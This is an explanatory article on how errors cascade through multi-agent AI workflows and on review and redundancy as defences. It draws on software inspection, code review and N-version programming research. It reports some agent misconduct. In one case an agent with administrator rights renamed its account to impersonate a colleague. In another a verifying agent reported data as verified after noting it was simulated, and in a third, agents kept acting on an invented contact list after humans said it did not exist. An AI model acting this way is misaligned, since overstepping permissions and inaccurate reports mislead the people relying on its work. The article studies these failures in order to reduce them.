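# Separate roles and review steps as protection against cascading errors in AI agent workflows

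## How errors spread through a multi-step agent workflow

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It plans an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result, and plans again. The program around the model, called the harness, runs this loop and sets the model's role, tools, memory and checks. A workflow is a task with many steps, where each step uses what earlier steps produced, whether one agent does all of it or several share it. An early mistake can make the final result wrong even if every later step goes well. Designers try to prevent this by dividing the work among agents with separate roles, and by placing checks between the steps or after the last one.

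A company that wants a market report on heat pumps might use four agents: a researcher to gather sales figures, an analyst to analyse them, a writer to write the text and a reviewer to review it. Each agent has a role, which is a fixed part of the work with its own instructions, information and permissions. Often another agent, the orchestrator, assigns the parts and collects the results. A handoff is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input, such as when the researcher passes a table of sales figures to the analyst.

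Suppose the researcher copies a forecast into the table as if it were a measured figure. The analyst correctly computes a growth rate from it, and the writer uses that rate to recommend a new factory. The draft contains only the percentage and the argument, so it doesn't show that the rate came from a forecast. This is a cascading error, a mistake that later steps treat as true and build on. A reviewer, a person or agent who judges another's work, could catch it at a gate or at an end check. A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop, return or correct the output before the next step uses it. A gate after the research step would compare the table with its sources. An end check happens once, on the finished report. By then the text agrees with the table, so only a reviewer who went back to the sources would find the error.

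The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, calls errors that spread between agents in this way "cascading reliability failures". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent typically accepts a dubious number that a human colleague might question, and uses it as a premise for its own work. In their invented example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". Although no other agent makes a mistake, a procurement agent then places rush orders for the materials, a planning agent rearranges the factory schedule, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

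*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the institute's follow-up, describes a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person contact list and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file under the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

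### Multiplying the steps

The usual way to estimate a workflow's success rate is to multiply the success rates of its steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, all ten steps of a workflow succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). *GraphFlow* (2026) applies the same calculation to a measured rate. In a clinical setting, 97.08% of calls across system boundaries succeeded, which would give a success rate of about 86% for a workflow with five such calls and 74% for one with ten.

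Small gains in the reliability of each step allow much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that a task can run for ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success falls below a chosen level s, where p is the chance that each step succeeds. For a 50% chance of success, the limit is about 14 steps when p is 95% and about 69 steps when p is 99%.

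This calculation assumes that the steps are independent with a constant success rate, and that nobody corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds very well. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a two-step example to show how far off the product can be. If each step succeeds half the time, multiplying the rates gives a one-quarter chance that both succeed. The true chance is one half if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

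Measured success rates on long chains have been well above the product of the individual steps' success rates. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, had 19 models carry out chains of up to 20 linked subtasks on simulated web services. If subtasks failed independently, the success rates on single subtasks would predict that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains succeed. The measured rate was 74.4%, excluding two groups of tasks with chains that no model had passed. The researchers give two likely reasons. First, a model that handles the early part of a service tends to handle the rest, so failures cluster in certain chains. Second, the grading covers only the last subtask and the earlier ones that matter for it, so some errors don't affect the result. Some errors in real workflows are similarly harmless, such as a wrong sales figure that the writer leaves out of the report.

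Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum over many turns. They then edited the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The larger that share, the more often the models made errors at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, and since most current agents run on such models, it probably matters less than it did. A false figure in a handoff is a different problem, because the input may show no sign of an error.

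Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced how errors spread through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through a run and were typically reused at about five recorded points before they surfaced. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. One verifying agent noted that the gym distances it had received were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one.

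These numbers have two limitations. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked even a subset of its annotations, although in 59% of the runs that had human labels, it placed the error's origin within one step of the step that people had marked as decisive. Wang and colleagues also looked only at failures, so their figures cannot show how often agents correct a mistake and go on to succeed.

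### When a check helps

It seems obvious that a check after each step should improve matters. It can also spoil good work, and a short calculation shows when it does. Let p be the share of steps that are correct before the check. Let d be the share of errors that the check catches and the agent then repairs. A check can also raise a false alarm, which is a rejection of correct work, and the "repair" that follows may break something. Let f be the share of correct work spoiled in this way. After the check, the share of correct steps is

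p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d.

Subtracting the original p gives a change of (1 − p)d − pf. The check therefore helps only if (1 − p)d is greater than pf, meaning that it repairs more errors than it introduces. The table shows this for a check that repairs 80% of errors.

| Correct before the check | Correct work spoiled (f) | Correct after the check | Ten steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | no check | 95% | 60% |
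| 95% | 0% | 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 5% | 94.25% | 55% |
| 99% | no check | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 0% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 99% | 5% | 94.85% | 59% |

When each step is 95% reliable, the check breaks even at an f of about 4.2%. At 99%, the break-even point falls to about 0.8%, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct work to damage. An unchanged check that helped with one model can therefore do harm with a better one.

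*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reaches the same condition by counting answers before and after an added model call. To raise accuracy, the call must correct wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate at which it corrupts right ones when 75% of answers start out right, and at more than 19 times that rate when 95% do. In one experiment, a Llama model solved 500 arithmetic problems again after being shown a Mistral model's worked solutions. It corrected 32 wrong answers and corrupted 114 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the roles were reversed, the Mistral model corrected 263 answers and corrupted 10.

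Models that check their own answers also fix some errors and introduce others. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that one self-correction system changed 10.8% of wrong answers to right and 3.9% of right answers to wrong. If those rates stayed fixed, the system would do net harm whenever more than about 73% of the initial answers were right. The rates vary with the task, so this threshold is only a rough guide. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that the problem is most relevant for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

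Few people have published these rates for a check in commercial use. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports them for the business agent Leni, in a vendor's test of its own product. After the agent edits a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates it and a small trained model compares the result with the task. The check raised no false alarms on 357 correct spreadsheets, but it flagged only 8 of 40 faulty ones. The agent repaired 6 of those 8, so d was 0.15. The check added 1.5 percentage points to the agent's score, while prompts and other structure added 9.5.

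Checks written in ordinary code can also work inside a single model's reasoning. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) used an algebra program to test each step of a mathematical derivation as the model wrote it. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, with 6–7% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

The formula also helps decide where to put a check. Ten unchecked steps at 95% give a correct report only 60% of the time, so about 40% of the reports reaching an end check are faulty, compared with 5% of the steps reaching a gate. With d at 80% and f at 5%, a single end check would raise the success rate from 60% to about 89%, while ten gates with the same rates would lower it to 55%. But it is hard to get d that high at the end, because the reviewer has to find a fault that several steps have hidden, and then someone has to redo everything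 that depended on it.

### What separate roles add, and what they cost

The idea of dividing work is much older than language models. In an August 1974 note, *On the role of scientific thought*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote about "the separation of concerns". One can study a program's correctness on one day and its efficiency on another, and Dijkstra thought that nothing is gained by tackling both at once. He added that the separation is useful "even if not perfectly possible". His note is about how one person orders their thoughts, but in system design the phrase has come to mean dividing a system into parts that each deal with one matter and depend little on the rest. This is close to the program modules that David Parnas described in 1972.

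Separating roles may help agents by reducing the context, or text, that the model has to take into account at each step. For example, an analyst agent that receives a clean table does not have to work through the researcher agent's abandoned searches. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell over long histories even when they contained no errors.

Roles can also come with narrower permissions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Without administrator rights, it could still have written to the wrong person, but it could not have renamed its account.

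Recorded handoffs between agents make it possible to locate a fault. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) had a planner, an executor and a critic answer the same question in turn, and compared each answer with the correct one. A stage "repairs" if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and "harms" if it does the reverse. Without such records, dividing the work makes faults harder to trace, because the evidence is scattered across several agents' contexts.

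Perhaps the most important benefit of separating roles is that the work is judged by a model that did not produce it. When Dastidar's team replaced the small checking model with the large model that had written the spreadsheets, the number of rescued tasks fell from 6 to 2. These were single runs, and the small model also had special training, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from independence. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have helped in 74% of the failures they studied, but they did not rerun any of them with such a reader. A separate judge is less useful if its errors are correlated with the worker's, meaning that both go wrong on the same inputs more often than they would by chance.

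These gains take extra tokens and time, because each additional agent has to read its share of the material again. In *COCO*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025) added a monitor to a workflow for arithmetic problems. The average time per problem rose from 15.6 to 22.7 seconds when the monitor was the same model as the worker, but was 15.0 seconds with a different model as monitor, so the delay depends a good deal on the design.

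Information also gets lost at handoffs. In another invented example from the Gradient Institute's 2025 report, an agent that manages a power grid passes on the message that a substation "is now stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to resume normal use, which causes a second blackout.

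A common remedy is the structured handoff, in which the output must fit a fixed format. Barrak found large but very uneven gains from it. With Claude Sonnet in all three roles, accuracy rose from 61% to 98% on programming questions but stayed at about 80% on logic questions. Some of the improvement may have come simply from answers no longer getting lost between stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, scored 99% on the programming questions both on its own and in a pipeline of three copies, with or without structured handoffs.

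## Modules, inspections and code review in human software teams

A structured handoff helps only if the work was divided at a sensible place. Software teams have argued for more than fifty years about where to divide work. Their members have checked one another's work for about as long, and some teams measured how many errors the checks found.

### Two ways to divide one program

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program among programmers. The program indexes lines of text, such as book titles, so that a reader can find each line under any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then prints all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. "War and Peace" therefore also appears as "and Peace War" and "Peace War and".

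The usual division follows the steps of the processing. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes the shifted versions, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a master module runs the others in order. Parnas used "module" to mean a responsibility given to somebody, which is close to a role in an agent workflow. Most of the modules work directly on shared tables in memory, so their programmers all have to know exactly how the tables are laid out.

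In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others, a principle he called information hiding. Only the line storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. Other modules use it to retrieve a character by line, word and position. Parnas then listed five decisions that were likely to change and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that might change | Modules affected, divided by steps | Modules affected, divided by decisions |
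|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into one memory word | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines, not the lines themselves | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

The same reasoning applies to many faults. If only the line storage module handles packed characters, a packing mistake is in that module and a programmer can repair it there. If several modules use the packed characters directly, any of them may contain the mistake, and repairing one can break the others.

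Parnas compared the two divisions by argument, without measurements. He had used the second division successfully in a class project, but he called his view that it was easier to understand a "subjective judgment". He also found a flaw in his own design. Its specification required the shifting module to deliver the lines in a particular order, which the other modules didn't need and which ruled out some simpler programs. The program also runs slowly unless the programmers take special measures, because its modules call one another so often.

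The heat pump workflow, with its researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, divides the work by steps. Parnas thought it "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart in this way. A designer following his advice might make one agent responsible for deciding which figures count as measured, and have the analyst and the writer ask that agent whenever they use a figure. The company could then change its rule about forecasts in one place. But if that agent wrongly classes a forecast as a measurement, both the analyst and the writer will get the same wrong answer.

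### Measuring how far a change can spread

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, mapped the dependencies between a program's files and used them to compare whole designs. One of their measures, propagation cost, is the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. If file A uses file B, and B uses file C, a change to C can affect all three files, a change to B can affect two, and a change to A affects only A. That makes six of the nine possible pairs, counting each file's effect on itself, so the propagation cost is 67%. If B no longer uses C, the propagation cost falls to four pairs in nine, or 44%.

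The researchers compared the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser, which began as a commercial product. The first version of Mozilla had a propagation cost of about 17%, compared with about 5% for a similarly sized version of Linux. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell to about 3%. In a program with 1,700 files, that would reduce the number of files an average change could affect from about 290 to about 50.

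Because this compares Mozilla with itself, differences between the two projects can't explain the drop. However, propagation cost measures only where a change could spread, so these figures do not show that the redesigned browser had fewer defects.

### Fagan's inspections at IBM

Modules can limit the damage from a fault, but somebody still has to find it. At IBM, Michael Fagan had teams formally inspect the detailed design before anyone wrote code from it, and inspect the code before anyone tested it. He wanted to catch errors early because he put the cost of repairs in the last half of a project at 10 to 100 times the cost near the start (*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, 1976).

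A design was ready for inspection once it was detailed enough that each statement would become three to ten instructions of code. Code was ready once it had compiled without errors. Neither could move on until its author had corrected every error the inspection found. Fagan thought a checkpoint without clear exit criteria was "too negotiable to be useful".

The usual team had four members: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. The moderator ran the inspection and preferably came from an unrelated project, to stay objective. If one person had both designed and coded the program, that person took the designer's role and a programmer from a similar project took the coder's. The inspection then had five steps:

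1. Overview: the team learns what the design is for and how it works.
2. Preparation: each member studies the documents alone, using checklists and a ranking of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. Inspection: a reader, usually the coder, explains the work in their own words and covers every branch of the logic at least once. The team looks for errors and leaves the solutions for later. The moderator records the type and severity of each error.
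4. Rework: the designer or coder corrects the errors.
5. Follow-up: the moderator confirms that every problem has been resolved. If the author reworked more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

The last step matters because a repair can introduce a new error. Fagan also limited meetings to two hours, since teams found fewer errors after that. He planned for a team to cover about 150 lines of operating system code an hour. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), a manual for its customers, told each site to adapt the exit and reinspection criteria, including the 5% rule, to its own work.

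In one IBM project, design and code inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. At the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the known errors in a business program (38 of 46 per thousand statements). Testing found the rest, and no errors appeared in the first six months of use. The program took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, while Aetna's estimating software had predicted 62.

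Fagan also measured how much time each inspection saved in part of a large operating system. The design inspection saved a net 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines of code, and the code inspection saved 51. With these two inspections, coding productivity rose by 23%. A third inspection, after the first tests, took 20 hours more per thousand lines than it saved, presumably because the earlier checks had left it too little to find. A gate does harm for the same reason when the work reaching it is already good.

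Fagan invented the method and worked at the company promoting it, and he warned that these results might not be representative. The 82% is also an upper limit, because undiscovered errors can't be counted. To allow for the possibility that people work harder when they know they are being studied, he took a random control sample after inspections had become routine. He also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are less formal meetings led by the person who did the work. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than the code from walk-throughs.

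### What lighter reviews find

Most teams no longer hold such meetings. In modern code review, a programmer submits a change through an online tool, and a colleague reads it, comments and eventually approves it. The change normally waits for approval before it joins the shared code, so the review is still a gate. But there is usually no moderator, and nobody has to explain the code aloud.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Six comments raised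 a high-level defect and five a security defect. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code made up 29% of the comments.

The interviews suggest that the share of comments about defects was low because reviewers often don't understand a change well enough to find its deeper faults, though the code may also have had few defects. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. A reviewer who is independent of the author therefore also needs to know the surrounding system. Fagan's inspections addressed this through the overview and preparation, which took time that lighter review saves.

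Review at Google is lighter still. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9 million reviewed changes. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, and the median time for the whole review process was under four hours. In a survey of 44 developers about a recent change, only 2 said the comments had found a bug, although all 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable. One of the company's first employees told the researchers that Google had introduced review mainly to make people write code that others could understand.

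Google leaves much of the routine checking to software. Before a change can join the shared code, programs check its style and run the relevant tests, and a developer must explicitly override any failure. Other programs add comments to the review, which developers can mark as "Not useful". Google repairs or switches off programs that get too many of these marks. This keeps false alarms down, and Sadowski and colleagues considered it critical for developers' trust in the results.

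### Does more review mean fewer defects?

The number of review comments is a poor guide to how many defects reach users. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) looked for a link between review and later defects in four releases of three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK). For each component, they calculated coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed. They also measured participation, such as how many changes went through without discussion or with only the author's approval. Their statistical models controlled for other likely causes of defects, including the component's size and earlier defects.

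Components with higher review coverage, the share of changes reviewed, tended to have fewer defects after release, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, 222 of the 254 components with defects after release had had every change reviewed. Low participation in reviews was linked to more defects than low coverage was, with an estimated increase of up to five defects per component, compared with up to two for low coverage.

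Better review might not have prevented those defects, because the poor review and the defects could have had the same cause. For example, one group of poorly reviewed Qt components began in an experimental area of the project with lax review rules. The code there may have been defective because nobody reviewed it, or because it was experimental.

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and then on data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed considerably depending on which of several overlapping measures the model included. Models without any review measures fitted the data as well or better. A component's later defects were most strongly related to its earlier defects, size and authorship.

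The researchers then used Bayesian networks, which map how the measures depend on one another, and found no direct link between review and later defects. Files that had often been defective tended to have more changes made without discussion, and also more defects later. Requiring more discussion of these files might therefore do little to reduce defects, because the lack of discussion might not be what caused them.

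These results don't show that review is useless. Chrome required a review of every change, and about 98% of changes in Qt 5.0 had one. Such data can compare reviews with more and less discussion, but they can hardly show what would happen without review. Neither study assigned reviews at random, so neither can establish cause and effect.

### Reviewers under load from AI-written code

Coding agents have made writing a code change much faster, but a person still needs time to understand it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by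 AI.

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied mostly on AI reviewers to cover the extra work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
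| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about as many changes per month as before, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A team can therefore keep its rule requiring human approval while its reviewers check changes much less closely.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Developers may have used AI for the safer changes, and the study's measures would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet or code that had become harder to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets.

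Human attention to code has fallen elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests made without AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for those made with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Reviewers also commented less on both kinds of change. By June 2026, they wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes made without AI. The gap is wider in public projects, where most pull requests by agents get no review and reviews of them by AI tools concentrate on style, according to the studies collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

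### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The easiest way to judge an AI reviewer is to count how often developers act on its comments, but this doesn't show whether the reviewer fixes more than it breaks. At the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of the AI reviewer's comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) argues that a resolved comment is not proof of a repair. A developer can close the comment without touching the code, or change the code without removing the fault. Some tools now decide automatically when a comment is resolved. The unresolved 26.2% is just as hard to interpret, because it can include both false alarms and correct warnings that developers ignored.

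*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) describes earlier research in which developers were more likely to change their code after a comment that was short, included a piece of code, or came from a requested review. How often developers act on a tool's comments can therefore partly reflect how the tool presents them, not only whether they are right.

To find out what AI reviewers miss, researchers have to start from code with known faults. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) gave Claude models plausible but wrong repairs to review. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific fault in how the code worked but still passed the repair. In another 106, it raised no concern. A gate based only on the verdict would let the repair through in all 269 cases. Also checking the comments could stop some of the 163, but the other 106 need a different remedy.

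Most of the false alarms in the same experiment concerned behaviour that the project's official repair shared, so the reviewer may sometimes have had a reasonable objection to both versions. Requiring evidence did not obviously separate good rejections from bad ones, since 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a repair, rightly or wrongly, included a demonstration, such as an input and the output it produced.

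AI reviewers also have trouble with faults that are not visible in the change itself. On *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of such reviewers, all four agents found severe defects more often than minor ones, but they found no memory defects, which usually show up only when a program runs. They also tended to miss defects that depended on other parts of the system. Human reviewers at Microsoft had similar difficulty with unfamiliar code. Giving an agent less to read can make its step easier, but a reviewer that sees only the changed lines may lack the context to judge them.

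The weakest results for AI review come from the written instructions for coding agents that many projects now contain. A mistake in these files can affect all the code an agent writes later. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of them. OpenCode found 3.9% of the problems that humans had raised, Claude found 3.2%, and Codex found fewer still. In one case, a human pointed out that the instructions mentioned a folder that did not exist, while OpenCode praised the same passage for its correct folder structure. These percentages don't count real problems that an AI reviewer found but the humans missed, and results for plain-language instructions may not apply to ordinary code.

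Meta uses AI review only where a mistake is likely to do little damage. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that first applies fixed rules and a risk score to each change. Risky changes go to people, while the rest go through an AI review and automatic checks and can then join the shared code without human approval. The system has handled hundreds of thousands of changes this way, and Meta later had to undo them only a third as often as other changes. One would expect a lower rate for changes chosen for their low risk, even if the AI review added nothing. A fairer test would send a random sample of the low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

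## Whether independent programs fail independently: the Knight–Leveson experiment

An AI reviewer does little to catch mistakes it would have made itself. Engineers met the same problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The system runs all N versions on every input and uses the majority answer. If one team makes a mistake, the other teams' versions should outvote the faulty one.

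L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the late 1970s, taking the idea from computer hardware with duplicate parts. If three versions each fail on a share p of the inputs, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on a share 3p² − 2p³. For versions that each fail on one input in a thousand, this is about three inputs in a million. Avizienis suggested that developers might also save money, because the individual versions would need less testing.

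By the mid-1980s, some safety-critical systems ran two versions of the same program. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs that controlled its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they differed too much. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. With only two versions there is no majority to follow, so a disagreement can only stop the work, as a gate does. The comparison misses an error if both programs give the same wrong output.

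### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes. They tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a program for a simulated anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

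Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. All were graduate students or final-year undergraduates, and they were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

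The researchers ran the 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average was about 700 failures per program.

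However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight versions failed at once. Some failures would coincide even if they were independent, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no version fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The chance P that at least two fail is 1 minus this product, minus the chance that exactly one fails. With the measured failure rates, P implies about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs, a tenth of the number observed.

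The statistical test measures this gap in standard deviations:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of inputs and K the number of coincident failures. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The result was 100.51.

The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university could not explain them. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can give the wrong answer when the angles are nearly equal. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, and forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the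 first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Voting still made failures much less common. On average, a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one. Knight and Leveson therefore did not reject N-version programming, but they advised against relying on it in critical systems until more evidence was available. They also warned that calculations assuming independence could greatly overstate its reliability.

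### The defenders' objections

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had tested a careless way of writing programs and not their method. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

One complaint was that the students had followed no required development standards, so their programs must have been poor. Knight and Leveson replied that the programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% for the 18 programs in an experiment by Kelly, although they admitted that Kelly's test inputs may have been harder.

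The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be enough for such software, but the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases served only to select programs for the experiment. More testing probably would not have removed the shared faults. In a separate study of eight programs, Leveson and a colleague had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together. Test designers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

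Another objection was that a six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ. A later study by Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson replied that it was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the programs more alike.

The UCLA group had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before accepting its programs, and took this as a contrary result. But different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and a vote depends on the programs' outputs. The group had not published the failure rates needed to test independence.

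The use of students is a limitation, but the critics' experiments had it too. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program still shared failures with one written by a Virginia student who had none.

A larger experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, gave the best answer to the critics. It used a development method close to UCLA's, and Kelly was one of the researchers. Its programs also did not fail independently. Voting among three programs again helped, reducing the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

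### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a simple explanation: some inputs are hard for everyone. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. A randomly chosen version then fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs. Two versions written separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so overall they fail together with probability

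E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be only (E[θ])². The extra term is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two teams can therefore work in complete isolation and still produce programs with correlated failures.

Suppose that every version fails 10% of the time on the hardest tenth of the inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs. Two versions both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard inputs, which is 0.1% of all inputs. That is ten times the 1% × 1% = 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

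This also shows that a reviewer's average accuracy can be a poor guide to d, the share of errors that a check catches and the agent repairs. When the second version checks the first, it is right on 99% of all inputs, but the first version's errors all occur on hard inputs, where the second is right only 90% of the time.

A majority vote among three such versions fails on 0.28% of the inputs, compared with 1% for a single version and 0.03% if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated a more demanding case, in which versions fail on two inputs in 10,000 and the target is less than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed when there is a moderate spread of difficulty across the inputs.

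A majority vote can correct only mistakes that a minority of versions make, so adding versions can increase the error rate. If 60% of programmers get a certain input wrong, a vote of three versions gets it wrong 65% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of versions grows.

In the model, all versions are random draws from one population of programmers. If two groups of programmers find different inputs hard, their programs will fail together less often. This is the main reason for combining language models from different companies.

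### Coding agents take the same test

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, using 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

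| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

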